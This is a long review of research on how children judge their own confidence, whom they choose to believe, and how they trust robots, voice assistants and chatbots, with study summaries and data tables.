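Both formulas subtract *R*₁, so bad luck on the first list raises both results. If luck varies independently from list to list and is unrelated to the predictions, the covariance of overconfidence and change equals the variance of the luck in *R*₁, which is always positive. Overconfident children will therefore seem to improve more even if confidence has no effect on memory. Averaging the first two lists, as Shin and colleagues did, reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it.

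Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, tested whether this could explain the finding. They first repeated the study with 30 children aged six to eight. The highly overconfident group again seemed to do better, because its recall declined less. But that group had started with lower scores, and by the end the two groups recalled about the same amount.

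Next they simulated 1,000 children under each of four sets of assumptions. Even when they assumed that overconfidence had no effect on learning, the 2007 analysis method produced an advantage for the overconfident children.

Finally, the researchers changed children's confidence directly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* describes how 64 children wore a device that supposedly measured their memory from their brain waves. The researchers told a random half that the device showed an excellent memory and the other half that it showed a poor one. This changed the children's confidence, but recall changed by about the same amount in both groups. When the researchers sorted the children by the 2007 method instead of by what they had been told, the apparent advantage came back.

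Hu and colleagues have a convincing explanation of the 2007 result, but they have not shown that confidence never helps. An experiment with 64 children could miss a small benefit, and a short memory task cannot show whether confident children choose harder books or stick with the violin longer. Still, these possible benefits now need evidence, while overconfidence is already known to lead to poor choices about what to study. Hu distinguishes encouraging a child from exaggerating her ability, and recommends feedback based on her actual effort, strategies and progress.

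### Teaching children to judge themselves

The simplest way to correct a child's confidence is to tell her whether she was right. Urban and Urban tried this with preschoolers aged about five and a half. In one experiment, 40 children solved number patterns, and in another, 59 solved patterns of objects. After each of 12 problems, the child rated how sure she was of her answer. The experimenter told a randomly chosen group of the children whether they were right, and then every child predicted how she would do on the next problem.

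Children who got this feedback made more accurate predictions in both experiments. But they solved fewer than half of the problems, so anything that lowered their confidence would have made their predictions more accurate. Their ratings of answers they had just given suggest they were not learning to spot their mistakes. After a wrong answer, they were not reliably less sure than children who got no feedback. They were less sure if the experimenter had just told them their *previous* answer was wrong.

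Urban and Urban conclude that the feedback acted as an anchor, a value that pulls later estimates towards it. The evidence for this is stronger in the second experiment. In the first, the two effects were similar in size (0.66 and 0.88, with standard errors of about 0.35 and 0.40), so it means little that only one was statistically significant. If the conclusion is right, feedback can improve calibration without improving resolution. A child who fails problem four can reasonably expect to fail problem five, but this doesn't help her decide whether her answer to problem five is correct.

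Two studies from the University of Bern in 2025 tested fuller feedback over several weeks. Children learned which food went with which animal, then chose the food from four pictures and pointed to one of four faces to show how sure they were. With result feedback, a recorded voice told them only whether they were right. With comparison feedback, it also told them whether their confidence matched the result. A child who was very sure of a wrong answer heard that it was a pity she had been so certain, and a child who was unsure of a wrong answer heard that her doubt was good. A control group played attention-training games instead.

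Before and after the training, the children learned the meanings of 16 Japanese characters and rated their confidence on a different scale, a seven-point thermometer. Any improvement from the training would therefore show up only if it carried over to new material.

*Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old’s Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* (Buehler, Ghetti and Roebers, 2025) analysed 127 children who had six training sessions. In *The role of metacognitive experience* (Kolloff, Ger and Roebers, 2025), 214 kindergarteners with an average age of 6.4 had 12 sessions. The table shows resolution in points on the thermometer, not as gamma.

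| Study | Training | Children | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buehler and colleagues | Comparison feedback | 51 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Buehler and colleagues | Result feedback | 33 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Buehler and colleagues | Control | 43 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Kolloff and colleagues | Comparison feedback | 71 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Kolloff and colleagues | Result feedback | 71 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Kolloff and colleagues | Control | 72 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

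Among the seven-year-olds, the comparison group gained 0.59 points relative to the control group. This gain was statistically significant in Buehler and colleagues' main analysis but not in a simpler one they had also planned. More than a third of the 0.59 points came from a decline in the control group. The comparison group also happened to start lowest and the control group highest, so regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap between them, but it could not have put the comparison group ahead, and that group finished 0.39 points higher. There may well be a real effect, but it is small, and the evidence comes from 11 classes, each of which the researchers assigned as a whole to one of the three conditions. Neither kind of feedback improved the children's memory.

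Among the kindergarteners, neither kind of feedback worked reliably better than the control games. Some of the differences between the three groups resembled those among the seven-year-olds, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Across all the children, overconfidence fell from 34 points to 28, mostly because scores rose from 35% to 40%. Average confidence fell by only about one point.

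Kolloff and colleagues consider several possible reasons for the failure. Six-year-olds may struggle to keep an answer, a confidence rating and a comment on both in mind at once. They may also care more about how hard they tried than about how well they did, or pay less attention to a recorded voice than to a person. In an earlier study, kindergarteners who got similar feedback face to face from an experimenter became better at noticing their errors, though they still missed about two-thirds of them. The app may even have taught the children to rush, because those in both feedback groups were answering about a second faster by the end.

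The test itself may also have made right and wrong answers hard for the children to tell apart, which would limit how much feedback could help. A child who gets 40% right with four options probably knows about 20% of the answers and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of those guesses right. Half of her right answers are then lucky guesses, which feel the same to her as her wrong answers. Answer speed was also a weak cue, since its link with accuracy was only 0.05.

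### Learning confidence from other people

In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and colleagues proposed that people learn some of their metacognition from one another. They accept that animals and infants can monitor what they are doing, but propose that people learn more sophisticated abilities from others, namely telling different feelings of confidence apart, working out what they mean, and communicating them. On this view, a boy who hesitates over a word and hears his father say "You're not sure about that one, are you?" learns to connect the hesitation with being unsure, and perhaps with looking the word up.

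There is good evidence that other people can change a child's confidence. Langenhoff's psychology dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, reports two preregistered experiments in which 136 American children aged four to six saw ambiguous evidence about how something worked, and then another person agreed or disagreed with them. Disagreement made the children less overconfident, and they searched longer for the right answer, especially when the other person was an expert. The theory is also consistent with some preschoolers' reliance on an experimenter's verdict about their last answer, and with the greater success of face-to-face feedback.

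It is much harder to show that children *need* other people for this. In Koriat and Ackerman's account, children learn what quick and slow answers mean from how those answers turn out, which a child could do alone with a jigsaw puzzle. Koriat and Ackerman also cite an experiment in which training changed, and could even reverse, how adults interpreted a feeling of ease. This shows that people can learn what such feelings mean, but they might learn it from events as well as from other people. The face-to-face study also differed from the app studies in its task and length, so the presence of a person may not be what mattered. Leckey and colleagues found that two-year-olds who talked more about mental states did not have better resolution at three. That finding doesn't support the theory, though it concerns what the children said and not what they heard.

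A stronger test would compare children whose parents or teachers often talk about uncertainty with similar children whose parents or teachers rarely do. Ideally, researchers would randomly choose which adults to train to do this more.

### What calibration practice needs

Calibration practice appears to need three things: the child commits to a judgement, sees her own result, and compares the two.

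A child should record how sure she is of an answer before she sees the result, because otherwise she can persuade herself that she knew all along. Urban and Urban describe experiments with eight- to ten-year-olds which suggest that children stay overconfident partly because they misremember how they did before. Writing "I'm very sure" next to the answer makes this harder. Rating confidence may also help directly, since in some experiments people who had to do so after each decision made more accurate decisions.

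A child should get results for her own work, and it seems best to give them one answer at a time. Buehler and colleagues' review of earlier research suggests that school-age children benefit more from feedback on each answer than from a total at the end. A child can learn from a total that she is overconfident, but not which answers she should have doubted.

There is less evidence that someone should point out to children how their confidence compares with their results. In Buehler and colleagues' study, children who stated their confidence and saw their results improved only if they were also told whether the two matched. Older children may make the comparison themselves, since some studies found that nine- and ten-year-olds judged themselves more accurately after result feedback alone.

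The kindergarteners in Kolloff and colleagues' study had all three and still did not reliably improve. The practice probably works only if the child is old enough to keep both the judgement and the result in mind, and if knowing the answers feels different from guessing them.

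## How do children decide whom to believe?

A child who notices she is unsure can ask someone, but then has to judge the answer. By about age four, most children prefer to learn from a person who has been right before. They respond to how confident a person sounds even earlier, but take longer to notice whether that confidence matches the person's accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which two people contradict each other, but young children are often much more trusting when they have only one person to ask.

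### The two-informant experiment

*Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) introduced the standard experiment. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) used films. In one, two women sit at a table, one in a pink shirt and the other in yellow. A man puts a brush between them and asks each to name it. One says "That's a brush" and the other says "That's a plate". The experimenter repeats both answers and asks the child what she thinks, and nearly every child answers correctly. After four familiar objects, the man brings out things that few children could name, such as a rubber squeegee or part of a toilet.

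For each new object, the experimenter first asks the child which woman she would like to ask. Then one woman calls it a "toma", the other calls it a "gobi", and the child chooses between the names. Both names are invented, so the child has to rely on what she remembers about the women. The woman in pink is the accurate one for half of the children, so a liking for pink cannot explain the results.

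Pasquini and colleagues varied how often each woman was right. In their first experiment, 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds each saw three films with different women. The table shows how often they chose the more accurate woman. Guessing would give 50%.

| How often the two women were right | Age 3: asked her | Age 3: believed her | Age 4: asked her | Age 4: believed her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
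| 100% and 0% | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 61% | 50% | 85% | 80% |

Four-year-olds did better than chance with every film, but three-year-olds did so only when one woman had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds distrust anyone who has made even one mistake, while four-year-olds keep track of who makes more. Some children, mostly three-year-olds, objected that both women were "not very good" when one had been right three times out of four and the other had never been right.

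The evidence that three-year-olds follow this rule is weaker than it looks in the table, because the differences between the films were not statistically significant. But three-year-olds failed again with the 75% and 0% film in a second experiment, which gives the claim some support.

The second experiment also tested whether four-year-olds were comparing numbers of mistakes or only trusting people who were always right and distrusting people who were always wrong. One woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, so children could not use either of those rules to choose between them. Four-year-olds still tended to believe the names the more accurate woman gave, though they did not reliably choose to ask her.

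Children don't seem to need to understand false beliefs to decide whom to believe. In a 2005 study, Koenig and Harris found that three-year-olds preferred an accurate person to one who kept saying she didn't know, but not to one who named things wrongly. They suggested that three-year-olds understand ignorance better than mistaken belief. Pasquini and colleagues tested this and found that children's understanding of false beliefs did not predict their choices once age was taken into account. Even the 18 children who got every false-belief question wrong chose the more accurate woman more often than chance. A child can apparently avoid an unreliable person without working out what that person believes, just as she doesn't have to think about her own knowledge to skip a picture she can't name.

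### How strong is the preference?

In *How Children Learn From Others*, Sobel and Finiasz describe a meta-analysis by Tong, Wang and Danovitch, which combined the results of many studies. It found that children aged three to six generally asked and believed the more reliable informant, and that age four was an important turning point.

*Children's Selective Trust*, a separate review by Tong, Wang and Li (2019), reports typical effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which here most likely means how many standard deviations the children's average was from the score expected by guessing. The median for believing the accurate informant was 0.61 at age three and 0.96 at age four. The median for choosing to ask her was 0.60 at age three and 0.80 at age four. If scores follow a bell curve, the medians for believing her mean that about 73% of three-year-olds and 83% of four-year-olds favour the accurate informant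 at least slightly. The four-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' easiest condition did unusually well, with a *d* of about 2.

Children also consider traits besides accuracy, such as whether an informant is attractive or belongs to their own group. The two reviews differ on what happens when these traits conflict with accuracy. In the meta-analysis, children still tended to believe the accurate informant, though they had no overall preference about whom to ask. In the 2019 review, the preference for the accurate informant disappeared, with medians of −0.03 for asking and −0.17 for believing.

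Sobel and Finiasz analyzed 63 papers covering 6,525 children, most aged two to five. Even the youngest groups could choose the better of two names, but older children were better at choosing whom to ask. Sobel and Finiasz suggest that choosing whom to ask is harder because the child must think about what each person knows. In everyday life, a child usually has to make this choice before hearing any answers.

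### Being right, sounding sure, and being sure only when right

Suppose Ruth and Omar each answer four questions and get two right. Ruth says she is sure of all four answers. Omar says he is sure of the two he gets right and is guessing at the other two. Ruth sounds more confident, but she has been right only two of the four times she was sure, while Omar has been right both times. If they disagree about a fifth question and both say they are sure, Omar is more likely to be right.

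Researchers who study informants say that Omar is better calibrated. They use the word loosely, since what makes him useful is mainly his resolution.

Children respond to confidence early. *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues) cites research in which two-year-olds took account of shrugs and tilted heads when deciding whose names for things to learn. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds, who preferred to believe a confident person over a hesitant one. When the hesitant person had been right before and the confident one wrong, the older children were more likely to side with the hesitant one.

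Gelpí and colleagues tested how people use calibration in five experiments. In the first, 296 adults learned about a machine that played music when certain blocks were on it. A cartoon character recommended one of two blocks, saying either that she knew it was better or that she was just guessing. After she left, an assistant tried both. In the clearest version, the block she recommended failed all six times and the other worked all six times. The character then came back with two new blocks and said she knew which one worked.

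Adults were less likely to believe her about the new blocks if she had claimed to know the first time than if she had admitted to guessing. Her first answer was equally wrong in both cases, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. Her earlier confidence made no clear difference when the evidence against her was weaker, with her block working on two of six tries and the other block on two of three.

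A simple calculation shows why a confident mistake is so damaging. Suppose 80% of people have good self-knowledge and misreport whether they know something only 1% of the time, while the other 20% say "I know" or "I'm guessing" at random. (These two percentages are the ones that best fitted the adults' choices.) If somebody said "I know" and it turns out she did not, the chance that she has good self-knowledge is

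(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 7%.

If she said "I'm guessing" instead, the chance is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 89%.

Gelpí and colleagues used this principle to build a fuller model that also estimates how knowledgeable the informant is in general. They compared it with simpler models of learners who ignore the informant's accuracy, her calibration or both. The full model fitted adults' responses in the first experiment far better than the simpler models did. It also did best in two further experiments, with 277 and 101 adults. In the second of these, two informants were wrong about the first pair of blocks, one while claiming to know and the other while guessing. When both later claimed to know but disagreed, adults favoured the one who had earlier guessed, by odds of more than two to one.

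### Three- and four-year-olds with the music machine

Gelpí and colleagues then gave 118 three-year-olds a real machine. Of those who saw no evidence about the blocks, 85% chose the one the adult recommended. Of those who saw the recommended block do worse than the other, only 19% chose it. But when the adult came back with two new blocks, 80% followed the new recommendation, so the children still trusted the adult after rejecting the mistaken claim. It made no clear difference whether the adult had first claimed to know or admitted to guessing.

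Gelpí and colleagues first reanalysed a similar experiment that some of them had published in 2016. For four-year-olds, the best model assumed that children tracked accuracy but not calibration. Converted to odds, the evidence favoured this model by about 11 to 1 over one in which children tracked neither, but only by about 3 to 1 over one in which they tracked both. The method penalises a model for each extra quantity it estimates, so the simpler model scores better when both fit the data equally well. For three-year-olds, the evidence that children tracked accuracy at all was only about 1.4 to 1.

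The fifth experiment, with 145 four-year-olds, made calibration easier to notice by putting two informants side by side. When one said she was sure and the other that she was guessing, 72% of the children followed the sure one. When both were sure and disagreed, 79% followed whoever spoke first. A separate group of 49 children saw both informants make the same mistake, one while sure and the other while guessing. Both informants then claimed to know about new blocks, and the children, unlike the adults, split about evenly between them.

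In this experiment, the model that best fitted the four-year-olds' choices tracked neither accuracy nor calibration. This is only weak evidence that they ignore accuracy, because both informants had made the same mistake, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. The experiment provides stronger evidence about calibration, but with 49 children the true split could be from roughly 41% to 68%, so it could have missed a moderate preference.

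### When does misplaced confidence start to count against someone?

In experiments by Kushnir and Koenig, described by Gelpí and colleagues, four-year-olds were willing to learn from a person who had earlier admitted to not knowing, but not from one who had been confidently wrong. This does not necessarily conflict with the music-machine results, where the person who guessed was also wrong. A person who says "I don't know" has not said anything false, so a child who only counts mistakes would prefer her too. But Gelpí and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Birch and colleagues in which children as young as four paid attention to calibration, along with several studies in which three- to six-year-olds did not.

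There can be good reason to doubt a claim even when the speaker has no record of mistakes. Kominsky and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Gelpí and colleagues, compared confident claims about things a person could find out, such as how many bones a rabbit has, with confident claims about things nobody could know, such as how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. Five- and six-year-olds deferred to confident people about both, while older children deferred only about things a person could know. To tell the two kinds of claim apart, a child has to consider how anyone could have found out the answer, which she can do the first time she meets someone.

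Preschoolers may also interpret confidence differently from adults. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that young children see it as a sign of a person's situation rather than of what the person is like. A child who thinks this way has no reason to distrust someone in a new situation because they were confidently wrong before. But from about age seven, children tend to think that people who avoid excessive confidence are nicer, more knowledgeable and better to learn from.

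At around eight, children also begin to weigh confidence more flexibly. *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Baer, Engelmann and Kidd with 92 children aged 5 to 10. The children played detectives looking for a guilty monster among four suspects with different numbers of spots. Two witnesses spoke with high or low confidence, and the child could pick any suspect, including one that neither witness had named.

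When one witness was more confident, children of all ages tended to believe that witness. When the witnesses disagreed with equal confidence, children aged eight and over often chose a suspect in between, for example one with six spots when the witnesses had said four and eight. Younger children showed no clear preference for the suspect in between.

Choosing the middle is sensible when people may have miscounted in either direction, but it would be a strange way to settle most disagreements. If one friend says 7 × 8 is 54 and another says it is 58, the halfway number, 56, is right only by luck. The experiment also didn't show children whether the witnesses had been right or wrong before, so it tested how children use confidence, not whether they notice how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Baer points out that children would need to adjust for people who are often overconfident.

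### Checking more after hearing mistakes

A child can sometimes check a claim herself instead of choosing whom to believe. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) tested what makes children do this. In their first study, 60 children aged four to six judged ten statements about animals in an electronic book. Half of the children saw only true statements, while the others saw some that were plainly false. Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles* gives "Hippos swim in outer space" as an example of a false statement.

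The children then saw 20 cartoon aliens in glasses, called zorpies, and heard that all zorpies have exactly three eyes. They could take the glasses off as many zorpies as they liked before deciding whether this was true. Children who had heard only true statements about animals checked an average of 2.17 zorpies, while those who had heard false ones checked 6.63. Some children in the second group checked all or nearly all of them, which raised the average, but the difference remained when the researchers counted any number above eight as eight.

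The claim about zorpies was true, so the extra checking did not change the answer, but it would have helped if the claim had been false. If two of the 20 zorpies had a different number of eyes, a child who checked two at random would have a 19% chance of finding an exception, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance. Orticio and colleagues made the same point with simulations based on the children's actual choices.

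In the second study, 62 children aged four to seven saw the animal statements as search results, each read in a different voice. The share of false statements ranged from 0% to 80%. Children checked more zorpies when more of the statements had been false, and this effect was stronger in older children. Since the voices differed, the children were probably not just losing trust in one speaker. They may have learned that the game contained tricks, which would help them during the game but may not make them check more elsewhere.

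Checking was also unusually easy, since children only had to tap a screen and every tap gave a clear answer. The mistakes were easy to spot too, as even the children who heard false statements judged an average of 8.4 out of 10 correctly. The studies did not test whether children become more careful after hearing mistakes they fail to notice, though that seems unlikely. Judith Danovitch, a psychologist who was not involved in the studies, told Scientific American that it is not yet known whether the effects last or extend to other subjects.

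### Only one person to ask

In the standard experiment, two people give different names for the same object within seconds. Sobel and Finiasz point out that this rarely happens in ordinary life. Hearing both names makes mistakes easier to notice, and a child who doubts one person can believe the other. A child with only one parent in the room, or one chatbot on a tablet, has to either believe the answer or go without one.

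Young children often believe a person who keeps misleading them. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, had an adult mislead three-year-olds about where a sticker was. The children quickly learned to search the other place when she marked the wrong one with an arrow, but they kept believing her when she told them the wrong place. They could learn from being misled, but they found it harder to discount what a person said. In *Living in a digital ecology*, preschoolers who met only one informant generally trusted a human who had been wrong, but not a voice assistant or robot that had been wrong.

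A child who believes an unreliable person may still have noticed that person's mistakes. Gelpí and colleagues cite research in which young children accepted claims from inaccurate informants when the children had no other source. If a child has no idea of the answer, following a person who is right even occasionally can be better than guessing. To find out whether a child trusts the person or just has no better option, researchers would need to ask her how sure she is of the answer or let her decline to answer.

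Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*. A stranger entered a room at a Chinese kindergarten where a child was playing alone. The stranger gave the child either the correct or incorrect names of her parents, then invited her to come out to a car for a gift. The table shows how many children in each group of about 15 left with the stranger.

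| Stranger | Age | Left after correct names | Left after wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3–4 | 69% | 57% |
| Woman | 5–6 | 47% | 7% |
| Man | 3–4 | 47% | 73% |
| Man | 5–6 | 27% | 7% |

Wrong names made five- and six-year-olds much less willing to go with the woman. For the man, the difference was four children against one, too small to rely on. Among the younger children, wrong names made no reliable difference. The larger *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* (2020), with 240 children aged three to six, also found that children were less willing to leave with a woman who had told them things they knew to be false. These tests are closer to real life, but they don't directly measure whom a child would learn from, because a child may refuse to go out of fear or because of safety lessons.

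Doing well on one task does not mean that a child is generally good at choosing whom to believe. *Savvy or Haphazard* compared tasks in which 176 children aged three to six could choose informants by their past accuracy, their confidence or whether they had seen the thing in question. How well a child did on one task mostly did not predict how well she did on the others. Short tasks measure individual children poorly, which would weaken any correlation between tasks, but the result is still a reason not to treat selective trust as a single skill.

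A child can count someone's mistakes only if she can recognise them. The children in the standard experiment already knew what a brush was, but children usually ask about things they don't know. They may then judge a person by how much that person tells them. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) gave 225 children aged 4 to 11 a choice between a speaker who said things that must be true, like "a dibleur is a dibleur", and one who said things that might not be, like "a dibleur is a bird". Even four-year-olds preferred to learn from the second speaker. They switched to the first only when the second was clearly wrong, which they could tell only about things they already knew.

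## Do children check machines as they check people?

Preschoolers check machines at least as strictly as they check people. If a robot misnames a familiar object, they become less willing to learn from it, and the youngest judge the robot more harshly than a person who makes the same mistake. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot, and teenagers in one French study could barely tell its good answers from its poor ones.

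Many children use talking machines from an early age. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* cites surveys in which 45% of 6- to 9-year-olds spoke to a smart speaker daily and about half of parents of 3- to 12-year-olds said their child had used generative AI.

### One robot or one person

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five in 2017 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. Each child watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new objects. Nobody offered a different name, so the child had to decide only whether to accept the new names.

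Children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. After hearing wrong names, the older children distrusted the robot and the adult about equally, while the younger ones distrusted the robot more.

In *Living in a digital ecology*, researchers randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, with an average age of just over four, to a voice assistant, a robot or a person, each either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted both machines when they were accurate. They kept trusting a person who had been wrong, but not a machine that had been wrong, which fits what the younger Singaporean children did.

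Young children may have some reason to treat people differently from machines, since an adult who calls a brush a plate is probably joking and may be serious the next time.

### A robot against a person

Results are less consistent when a child has to choose between a robot and a person. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed videos of both naming objects to 111 children aged three to six. When only one had been reliable, children preferred the names the reliable one gave. When both had been reliable, they leaned towards the robot. They also tended to think that an unreliable person, but not an unreliable robot, had been wrong on purpose.

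Three-year-olds in other studies were less keen on robots. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, used informants that communicated without words. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent person. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot, although it showed few signs of having a mind. Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, summarises an earlier study with the same pattern, in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot over an incompetent person and three-year-olds had no preference. The results were the same whether the robot looked like a human or a truck.

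Most of these results make sense if three-year-olds start out trusting people more than robots. They would then trust a person who has been wrong about as much as a robot that has been right, and more than a robot that has been equally wrong. By five, children give more weight to accuracy than to who is speaking.

The preference for the robot in Stower and colleagues' study does not fit this account. Novelty may explain it, since PsyPost's *young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* points out that children's initial interest in robots could bias their answers. Li and Yow would also have been less likely to detect such a mild preference, because a child who meets only one accurate informant has little reason to reject the names it gives.

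### Losing trust in a partner

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tracked changes in trust during an online guessing game. The players, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults, each had a recorded partner, either a young woman or a small humanoid robot. In each of eight rounds, the partner chose one of three made-up names for a strange object. The player then chose a name, and the game showed whether each of them was right.

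The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, some partners admitted it, some admitted it and apologised, and some gloated that they had given the wrong name on purpose. The table shows the percentage of players who chose the partner's name, with the range across versions of the game. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Round | Partner's mistakes so far | Children | Adults |
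|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children forgave one mistake but not two. The six- and seven-year-olds followed the partner less than the younger children did, even while the answers were still right. Their trust also fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 33 for adults. Children trusted the robot and the woman about equally overall, so the older children were stricter than adults with both.

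The main exception was that six- and seven-year-olds kept more trust in a robot that apologised than in a woman who did. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children take a person's apology as good manners but a robot's as sincere. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis that divided the children by age, partner and reaction, so it needs repeating before anyone builds apologies into a tutor.

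### What kind of mind, and what kind of question?

Children's beliefs about machines partly explain how much they trust them, but studies have reached different results about which beliefs matter. In *Living in a digital ecology*, beliefs about the informant's agency helped explain how much children trusted voice assistants and people. Flanagan and colleagues found that children trusted the robot more if they thought it knew the answers to a lot of questions. Their trust did not depend on whether they thought it could think for itself or tell good from bad, although an earlier study had found a moderate link.

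In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) directly varied children's beliefs about robots in three studies with 287 children aged six to nine. The children saw pictures of robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter described one as able to understand and remember things, another as able to feel happy, sad or loving, and another as able to feel hunger and pain. In the first study, children also heard about a robot with none of these abilities, and they wanted to learn from it least. From about age eight, children wanted to learn from the robot that could understand and remember more than from the one that could feel hunger and pain.

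In the last study, children trusted the understanding robot over the loving one on factual matters, but not in a social task. So by the early school years, children consider what a machine is good at as well as whether it seems human. However, they knew what each robot could do only from the experimenter. Children don't get such a clear description of a chatbot, which can sound warm whether or not its facts are right.

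Children may also apply different standards to what a machine tells them. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children were more likely to trust a teacher's scientific explanations when they were not circular, but may not have judged a voice assistant's explanations the same way. The researchers suggest that children see voice assistants more as tools for getting information, which might make them less critical of the assistants' reasoning.

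### What children say about chatbots

In Murugavel and Girouard's *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, 125 children aged 7 to 14 said whether they would ask a doctor, a grown-up or an AI chatbot about their own health. They preferred the doctor to the chatbot 98% of the time, but the grown-up to the chatbot only 60% of the time. Some children recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but cannot experience or empathise. A preference for doctors on medical questions is weak evidence of whom children would ask about homework, where the alternative may be a parent who doesn't remember the material.

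In an interview with the podcast Parenting Understood (2025), Girouard-Hallam described trust in technology over people as an "inverse U" that is low in young children, peaks at about seven to ten, and falls as children become more discerning. Flanagan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with six- and seven-year-olds less trusting than adults. Both patterns can be right, because a seven-year-old may expect a machine to know more than her mother and still quickly stop trusting it once she sees it make mistakes.

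Education Week (2025) reports on research with 43 students entering grades six to nine. The students were well aware that AI gets facts wrong and could get in the way of their learning.

Researchers have also begun to measure trust in AI with questionnaires made for children. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) developed the K-AI Trust Questionnaire with 289 children, and the final statistical check of its structure used data from 85 of them. One part covers a child's general tendency to trust technology. The other is about an AI system the child has just used, and covers how reliable and fair the system seems, how well the child understands and controls it, and how comfortable the child feels.

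A single score from such questions can show whether one child trusts a system more than another, but not whether either trusts it too much, because that depends on how often the system is right. A child could also score high because they enjoyed the conversation.

Children may not mean the same thing by "trustworthy" as adults do. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners in the United States, from second-graders to high-school students, built their own chatbots. They used three-level sliders to set how the chatbot would sound. At the lowest level of confidence, it hedged its answers, and at the highest, it stated them flatly. At high transparency, it pointed out its limits and sources. The table gives the average settings, where 1 is low, 2 is the default and 3 is high.

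| School level | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger students made their chatbots sound more confident, while high-school students made theirs more open about their limits. The age groups attended different programmes, and only 15 high-school students took part, so age may not fully explain the difference.

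Middle-school students built 34 chatbots for hobbies and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because each did what it was meant to do, even though one was meant to be wrong. A student who thinks this way could tell a researcher that she trusts a chatbot even if she doesn't believe its answers.

### What they do with the answers

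In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) watched 63 French students aged 14 and 15 use ChatGPT on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, either precise or vague, and the vague questions tended to produce poor answers. The students rated every answer, and the researchers separately judged whether each one explained the science or gave only vague or isolated information.

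Students rated 76% of the good answers and 71% of the poor ones as useful. Only 14 students asked follow-up questions, 22 in total. On average, students explained the science correctly in about half of the problems. Students who said beforehand that they knew more about the topics were worse at telling good answers from poor ones.

The 71% may overstate how gullible the students were, because it includes answers they rated as "general/incomplete", which is a fair description of a vague answer. Still, few students who noticed that an answer was incomplete asked for more. When they had just judged a suggested question to be bad, they used it anyway 76% of the time. Their problem was partly one of control, since they often did not act on their doubts.

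The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model would probably answer a vague question better. It also had no group that received the same answers from a person. Abdelghani and colleagues cite earlier research in which ten-year-olds recognised unsatisfying answers and asked for more, and they suspect ChatGPT's authoritative tone explains the difference. That is plausible, but teenagers might be just as passive with a confident teacher. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025) planned a fairer comparison, in which 216 children aged 7 to 14 would judge either a human's or a chatbot's answers to health questions.

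Some of this passivity seems easy to change. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave similar problems to 116 French students aged 13 to 15. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised judging answers and improving questions. After using a vague suggested question, the workshop students followed up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop students were also better at judging whether the answers were correct.

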